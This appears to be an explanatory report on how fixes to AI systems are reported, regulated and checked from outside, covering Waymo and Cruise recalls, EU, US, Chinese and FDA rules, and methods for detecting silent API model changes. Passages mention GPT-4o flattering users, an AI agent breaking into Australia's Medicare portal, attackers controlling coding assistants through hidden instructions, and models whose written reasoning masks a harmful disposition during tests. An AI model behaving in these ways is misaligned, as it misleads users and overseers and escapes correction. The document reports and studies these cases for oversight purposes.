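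| Passing school buses | 17 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 21 days after |
| Entering flooded roads | Only a stopgap, on 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Before the final repair |
| Entering construction zones | 29 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 17 days before |

The Straits Times reported that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Waymo had finished the repair for one 13 days earlier, but did not yet have a remedy ready for the other.

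In five of the six cases in the table, the report arrived within five working days of the board's decision. The gates-and-chains report took seven. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives no reason for the two extra days, and the regulator's letter, NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), doesn't mention them. They matter much less than the 126 days between the completed repair and the board's decision.

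That case had lasted even longer. The regulator opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and soon asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains. Waymo had already listed these barriers as "an area for improvement" and was working on updates. It reported further collisions while the two sides discussed how to compare the risks of self-driving cars. The formal report came 364 days after the investigation began. Waymo says its board acted "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". That explanation is not an admission that the earlier software was unreasonably dangerous.

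The regulator knew about the fault during that year, but the public had no recall report explaining it and its repair. The same was true, for a shorter time, of the towed truck. Two Waymo cars had hit the same truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a few minutes apart, because they wrongly predicted how it would move as it was towed backwards at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists five discussions with the regulator before the company filed, the first four days after the crashes. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2024) dates the report to 13 February. Waymo considered the situation exceptionally rare, and neither collision caused an injury, so it had a better case for hesitating than it did with the school buses.

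The utility-pole recall was much faster. A Waymo car hit a pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, and NHTSA received the company's report 20 days later (NHTSA, 2024). Waymo decided to report while it was still installing the last map updates. A company can evidently work on a repair and its legal assessment at the same time, at least for a simple fault.

### What the report contains and who receives it

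A recall report identifies the affected vehicles or software versions and estimates what share of them have the defect. It also describes the safety risk, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. The best reports are precise enough to help other developers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that a car could hit a pole only if four conditions held together:

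- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Another robotaxi company could build a test from this list. Other reports are less helpful. The construction-zone report gives two possible causes without matching them to particular incidents. Waymo also tends to leave the defect-cause field blank, although it sometimes explains the cause elsewhere in the report. None of its reports describes the tests of a repair in enough detail for an outsider to judge them.

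In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer also has to notify owners and dealers. Waymo sends no such notices because it owns all the affected cars and has no dealers. The notices are meant to get owners to bring in their cars or accept an update, and Waymo can update its cars without anyone's help. But the people at risk from a robotaxi are mostly its passengers and other road users, and no one is required to notify them. They can learn of the defect only from the public report, the news or Waymo itself.

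### Is "recall" the right word?

Many people take "recall" to mean that a product must be returned. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, complained in 2023 that the word was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. Waymo (2024) made a milder version of this point about its first recall. The company wrote that recalls are typically used to tell owners their vehicle needs a repair, whereas it was using this one to tell the public about an update it had begun installing two months earlier. Its ride service had continued throughout.

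The old vocabulary can produce odd results. The tracking website advises readers of the school-bus recall to look up their vehicle's identification number and contact an authorised Waymo dealer. In its letter about gates and chains, the regulator notes that Waymo updated the software "free of charge", although there was no customer other than Waymo to charge.

A more serious version of the complaint concerns incentives. If the word "recall" makes a routine repair sound alarming, a company may delay an update, or call it an improvement, to avoid bad publicity. An owner who has learned that most recalls need no action could also ignore one about failing brakes.

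These are good arguments for a different name, such as "safety update notice", but they do not justify dropping the report. Waymo had put on record what it changed in the school-bus repair and when it finished, which helped the regulator ask in November 2026 whether the repair had worked. Without a public date for the repair, outsiders could not have separated the incidents before it from those after it, and Waymo could more easily have treated each new violation as a separate problem.

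An earlier report would have been even more useful. If Waymo had filed by 6 November 2025, Austin's school district would have known the cause of the violations and could have seen that the installation was still under way. It had only Waymo's assurance that the updates were in place.

### China's rules on vehicle updates

China's market regulator similarly announced in 2020 that manufacturers must still file a recall when they correct a defect over the air. In February 2025, the regulator and the industry ministry issued a joint notice tightening supervision of driver-assistance systems and over-the-air updates. Manufacturers must register updates with the authorities before sending them out, and an update that removes a safety defect must still go through the recall process.

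Registering updates before release gives officials a record of changes that a manufacturer has not described as repairs. They can later compare this record with crash reports and ask whether an "improvement" actually corrected a fault. The US regulator had to write to Tesla to get this kind of information. But the Chinese approach takes more time and paperwork, and a delay could be harmful if the update corrects a dangerous fault.

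### Reports about general AI models

General AI models come under different laws, which mostly require a report only after serious harm or a grave loss of control.

The EU AI Act applies its reporting duty to providers of the most capable general models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". They have to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. National authorities may also need a report. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

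- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The reporting duty has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published the month before, sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report about disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident ends. Neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to publish these reports.

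California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

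New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses broadly similar definitions. It requires large developers to report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

#### Would a quickly corrected fault qualify?

Repairing a fault quickly does not cancel any of these duties, because they depend on what the fault has already done. But a quick repair may prevent the harm that would have triggered a duty.

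The flattering version of GPT-4o probably would not have had to be reported under any of the three laws. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and an unpleasant or unwise answer is not a serious incident in itself. The EU duty could apply if OpenAI learned, even months after the rollback, that the model had contributed to a user's death. This would be difficult to establish, since the user might have acted for many other reasons.

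The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is harder to classify. A similar break-in at a European agency might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but the agent was an internal model that had not been publicly released, so lawyers could dispute whether the reporting duty applied. The break-in would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's law, because it injured nobody and an unauthorised intrusion alone does not meet the law's definition.

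US vehicle law has a much lower threshold for reporting. Waymo had to report the school-bus fault even though no car had hit anyone, because passing a stopped bus endangers children. If a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice for two days, there might be no public record of it if nobody could show that a user had come to serious harm.

Lawmakers have a reason to set a higher threshold for general models, because people use them for almost everything and a duty to report every unwanted behaviour would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. A narrower duty could cover faults that might plausibly have caused death or serious injury and that reached many users before the repair. This would require judging what was plausible, but the US vehicle regulator already asks manufacturers for a similar judgement.

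### Security flaws and liability in the EU

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as apps, smart speakers and household robots, to report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

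The reporting duty covers a coding assistant that attackers are controlling through hidden instructions, if the assistant counts as a product under the Act. Sending a patch on the first day does not remove the duty. The Act does not cover a fault that involves no attacker, such as an assistant flattering its users, unless it also creates a security problem. It generally leaves cars and medical devices to their own safety laws.

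The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead makes manufacturers pay for harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under older rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that a defect did not exist when it sold the product. Under the new directive, it can't use that defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

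A manufacturer therefore has good reason to correct a dangerous fault quickly, but a correction does not erase its liability for earlier injuries. This could tempt a company to fix the fault silently, since a public account might help injured people bring claims. The directive reduces that temptation by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and by not treating a product as defective merely because the manufacturer later released a better version. The company's records of why it wrote the update might still prove a claimant's case.

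### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices before the manufacturer has made them. Normally, a significant change to a device needs a new review. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

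Suppose a company sells a model that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner if each new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms. The company could then release any version that meets these conditions without seeking approval each time.

Unlike reporting afterwards, advance review lets the regulator examine the tests before patients depend on the result. It also makes the company choose its pass mark before it knows how the new version will score. For a repair to how self-driving cars respond to school buses, a regulator could have required in advance that cars stay stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm, and that the tests include the answers remote staff give.

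A plan approved in advance works only for changes that someone can foresee. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an unexpected combination of a new prediction method and an old feature, and a plan for either one might have missed it. A repair outside the approved plan may need a new review, which would delay an urgent fix. Even with advance approval, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days.

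### The cost of leaving facts out: Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misjudged the collision and did not detect that she was underneath.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met officials that day and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff did not mention the dragging aloud and relied on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written crash reports to NHTSA.

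On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In November, it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. The repair took weeks, but the company never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

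The official penalties were small by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Concealment was only one cause of Cruise's collapse. The crash was horrific, Cruise already had a poor relationship with San Francisco's authorities, and its business was losing money heavily. But a full account on the first day would have given officials no reason to ask what else the company was hiding. It would also have drawn attention to the dragging, which Cruise could correct because the car's software caused it, unlike the first impact, which the human driver caused.

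### Comparing the reporting regimes

The table leaves out the Product Liability Directive, which creates no duty to report.

| Regime | What a company has to report | Deadline | Who receives the report | After a quick repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | Safety defects, even if nobody has been hurt | Five working days after it knew or should have known | NHTSA, which publishes it | Still due |
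| Chinese vehicle rules | Over-the-air updates, with a recall filing if one removes a safety defect | Registration before release | Industry ministry and market regulator | Recall filing still due |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general models | Without undue delay; usually 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and sometimes national authorities; no duty to publish | Still due if serious harm has occurred |
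| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency; only summaries are public | Still due if the incident qualifies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Still due if the incident qualifies |
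| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours | National cyber response team and ENISA | Still due |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Corrections that reduce a risk to health | Generally ten working days | FDA | Still due, even with an approved change plan |

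## Checking corrections from outside, and what users trust

A recall filing or incident report is a company's own account of its repair. Anyone who wants to check that account needs separate evidence, and the amount available depends on the kind of system.

### What outsiders can see

Corrections to robotaxis are the easiest to check from outside. Recall filings give the dates of the faulty software and the repair, and the cars drive in public, so Austin's school district could count violations with its own cameras. The owner of a phone or household robot can usually look up its software version and read the release notes, but a note that just says "bug fixes" doesn't explain which behaviour changed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the old and new versions side by side.

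Outsiders can judge a hosted model only by its version name, the provider's notes and the model's replies. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about the models they offer through a programming interface (API). All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but providers also use aliases, general names that they can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine publish a list of which version each alias currently stands for.

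Eight companies publish release notes, mostly about new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) record changes in how an existing model behaves, and two point out changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated model version the chatbot uses.

Even an exact version name is only the provider's claim about which model is running. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, comes closest because it identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. In their study, one person did all the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some individual scores may be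 disputable.

### From test scores to statistical tests

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The study also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

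These figures may partly reflect changed habits rather than lost ability. Chen and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's decline on prime numbers to it becoming less likely to follow prompts that asked it to reason step by step. A model could also fail the code test by adding a sentence of explanation to correct code. The user gets a worse result either way, but a new prompt may be enough to fix a changed habit, while restoring a lost ability may need more training.

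The study is also weak evidence of secret updates because it compared versions that were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. *Test Before You Deploy*, however, describes the changes as happening without a new version.

#### How Model Equality Testing works

A score on a set of questions can stay the same while the answers change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare the answers themselves. Their test has five steps:

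1. The tester fixes a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia.
2. The tester collects about ten replies to each prompt from a reference model and ten from the service under test, which makes 250 from each. Each reply is up to 50 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
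4. The program averages these counts within the reference set (*S*₁₁), within the test set (*S*₂₂) and between the two sets (*S*₁₂). It then calculates the distance *M* = *S*₁₁ + *S*₂₂ − 2*S*₁₂.
5. To find out whether *M* is larger than chance would produce, the program mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates *M*, many times over. If the real *M* is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the two models differ.

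Suppose two replies from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different sets match at 9. Then *M* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be close and *M* would be near zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save computing costs. In the median case, it detected the change 77.4 per cent of the time, but it did much worse on the smallest reduction in precision. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were about Wikipedia articles. This supports the concern that retraining a model to fix one behaviour will affect others.

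The researchers then tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models as a reference. Eleven services gave answers that were detectably different from the reference. Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each test cost a dollar or less. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers declare this interest in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

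When a model's weights are secret, the tester has to use the service's earlier replies as the reference. Comparing new replies with them shows whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was originally running the promised model.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Occasional tests can miss a change for months, but frequent ones cost more and raise more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed.

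Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities, which some services return along with a reply. These numbers show how likely the model was to produce each possible token, so they give much more information than the text of a single token. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities from one period with those from the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

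For over four months, they monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. To limit false alarms, they counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. None was among the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected models with published weights. When the researchers asked four providers about some of the changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

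*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. The method looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two first tokens. Even a tiny change in the weights can make the model always give the same one. The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving three identical answers to any one prompt, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

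This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the replies. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log: the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Such monitors could also help providers, who don't always notice their own mistakes. The same paper cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

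### What a detected change doesn't reveal

#### Its cause

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a monitor detected a change in a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail explained that a machine had failed and it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. The model's weights may have been unchanged. Without Parasail's help, outsiders could not have distinguished the hardware move from a small update.

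Conversely, a passed test does not prove that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts. An update that changes how a model responds to suicidal users might not affect how it continues a Wikipedia article.

#### Whether the fault is gone

A general test for change can't show whether a repair worked, so outsiders have to try to provoke the fault itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT this way for flattery and related faults. Another language model played a user who believed conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. They rated each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing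 with the user.

In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, so OpenAI had made real progress since the rollback of April 2025. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The study covered only 56 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately with each other, so its exact figures are less reliable than the large difference between the models.

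The result also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behaviour in the chat window. Most outside testers use the API because they can automate it, so they may be measuring behaviour that ordinary users never encounter.

The results also depended on the test date. In August 2025, another project found that GPT-5's chat model, reached through the API, showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same model name in October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The name ended in "latest", so customers could expect updates, but nothing in it indicated that one would be so large.

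Some models can also pass a test for the fault while the tendency behind it remains. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its answers to test questions looked normal until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan created the fault deliberately and tested only two small models, so the effect may differ in large commercial ones. But customers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so it makes sense to test a repair in both settings.

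#### Who else receives the change

A tester sees only what the provider sends to their account. If a provider gives a new version to 1 per cent of accounts, a tester with one account has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If it sends 1 per cent of all requests to the new version, only two or three of the 250 replies in Gao's test will come from that version, far too few to detect. Using many accounts in different countries would help, but a provider can also choose a model according to the conversation, so a standard set of prompts may never trigger the switch.

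### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

These tests help people decide whether to believe a provider. Users may also lose trust because an update worked as intended and removed something they valued.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored the old model for paying subscribers after strong protests, many of them posted under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, reports that some users had built their work around the model's habits and lost access to it without warning. Others missed its personality or objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

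GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, which made its flattery hard to separate from what users liked about it. A user may find a reply warm when a safety tester marks it as flattery. This doesn't mean that OpenAI should have kept the flattery, but a developer that measures only whether a fault is gone will not notice if the new version is also colder or less useful for writing fiction.

OpenAI tried to preserve some of what these users liked. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 January that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic replies are. It would therefore retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, as only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. It may also represent a lot of people, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users the previous October.

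This time users had 15 days' notice, and OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". The model remained available through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions of it.

### Switching models in the middle of a chat

In September 2025, between the restoration and the final withdrawal, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a safety system that could send individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a more careful model. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

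OpenAI had announced the general plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). But The Decoder noted that the company had then described the system as a response to "acute distress", which is much narrower than emotional topics. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the system off at the time and that it was unclear when ChatGPT had switched models. A blog post published weeks earlier did little to help users tell which model had written a particular reply.

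Some users suspected that OpenAI was really trying to save money. One complained on the company's forum, in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), that ChatGPT had rerouted messages with no emotional content. Such errors could occur even if OpenAI had no hidden motive. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in acute distress, and the system reroutes 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of all others. Out of 100,000 messages, it will correctly reroute 90 and wrongly reroute 999. About 11 in 12 of the users who notice a switch will then be right that they were not in acute distress.

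The system could still be worthwhile if those 90 people get much better help and the other 999 suffer only a change of tone. A label on each rerouted reply would be easy to add and would remove the suspicion of secrecy, but it might embarrass someone in distress or reveal that the system had classified them. A neutral label that gives only the model's name would reduce that problem.

### Does admitting a fault raise trust?

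How a company handles a change can matter to users as much as the change itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the #Keep4o protests by theme. About 15 per cent were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, slightly more than the share on people's experiences with GPT-4o.

These posts can't show whether admitting a fault raises or lowers trust. Satisfied users had little reason to join the protest, and everyone was reacting to the same company's conduct, so there is no comparison group. To create one, a provider that had repaired a fault could randomly assign users to receive either a vague promise of improvements or a plain account of what had gone wrong. Researchers could then ask how much each group trusted the product and observe how often people checked its answers.

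Higher trust is not always better. If a chatbot still flatters people in nearly every reply, a notice that makes them check its advice is more useful than one that reassures them. The experiment should therefore also measure whether people trust the repaired product more than one that still has the fault.

### Giving users more control

#### Keeping old versions

Customers who stay on a dated version to avoid unwanted changes also keep its known faults. Withdrawing a version from one service may not remove it elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

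Testers can also use old versions to check repairs, by giving the same prompts to the old and new versions on the same day. A provider could withdraw a dangerous version from general use but keep it available to approved testers. This would protect ordinary customers from the old fault and still let outsiders check whether the new version had removed it.

OpenAI lets organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts keep using some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

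#### Notice and change logs

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a way for customers to use advance notice. They write down the standards their product must meet, automatically test the new version against them, and adopt it only if it passes. A tutoring company might require that the model never give away the answer to an exercise. This works only if the provider keeps the old version running during the tests. An urgent repair also can't wait for every customer to finish testing.

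A provider can publish a change log entry when it releases an urgent repair. The entry should give the fault, the affected versions and the date, so that outsiders know what to test. Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers should also log changes to system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, because these alter behaviour without changing the model's name. A log depends on the provider's honesty, but monitoring can help check it. If a monitor repeatedly detects changes that the log doesn't mention, customers can ask the provider about those changes.

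#### A right to refuse

Customers would have the most control if they could refuse an update. Refusing a change in tone is easier to defend than refusing a safety repair, as is also the case when owners delay installing an update. A business that refuses a repair may also be making that choice for its own users without their knowledge.

Providers could avoid some of these conflicts by releasing safety repairs separately from changes in style. Someone who liked GPT-4o's warmth could then accept a repair for harmful advice and refuse a new personality. Safety and style changes are hard to separate when both come from the same training, so letting users adjust the tone may be more practical, though it would not satisfy people who want exactly the old model.

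#### Independent tests of the repair

Independent testing is the only one of these measures that directly checks whether the fault has gone. But six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Most of these terms are general bans on using the service to develop competing products. They may not be aimed at researchers, but a cautious university might still abandon a study rather than risk losing access. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, if the testers publish their methods and notify the provider.

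Testers should keep some of their prompts secret, since a provider that knows them all can train its model to pass. They should also test the product as people use it, with its usual system prompt and filters, and repeat the test after later updates. Like engineers checking for regressions, they should first run the unchanged model twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance, as Kaplan does.
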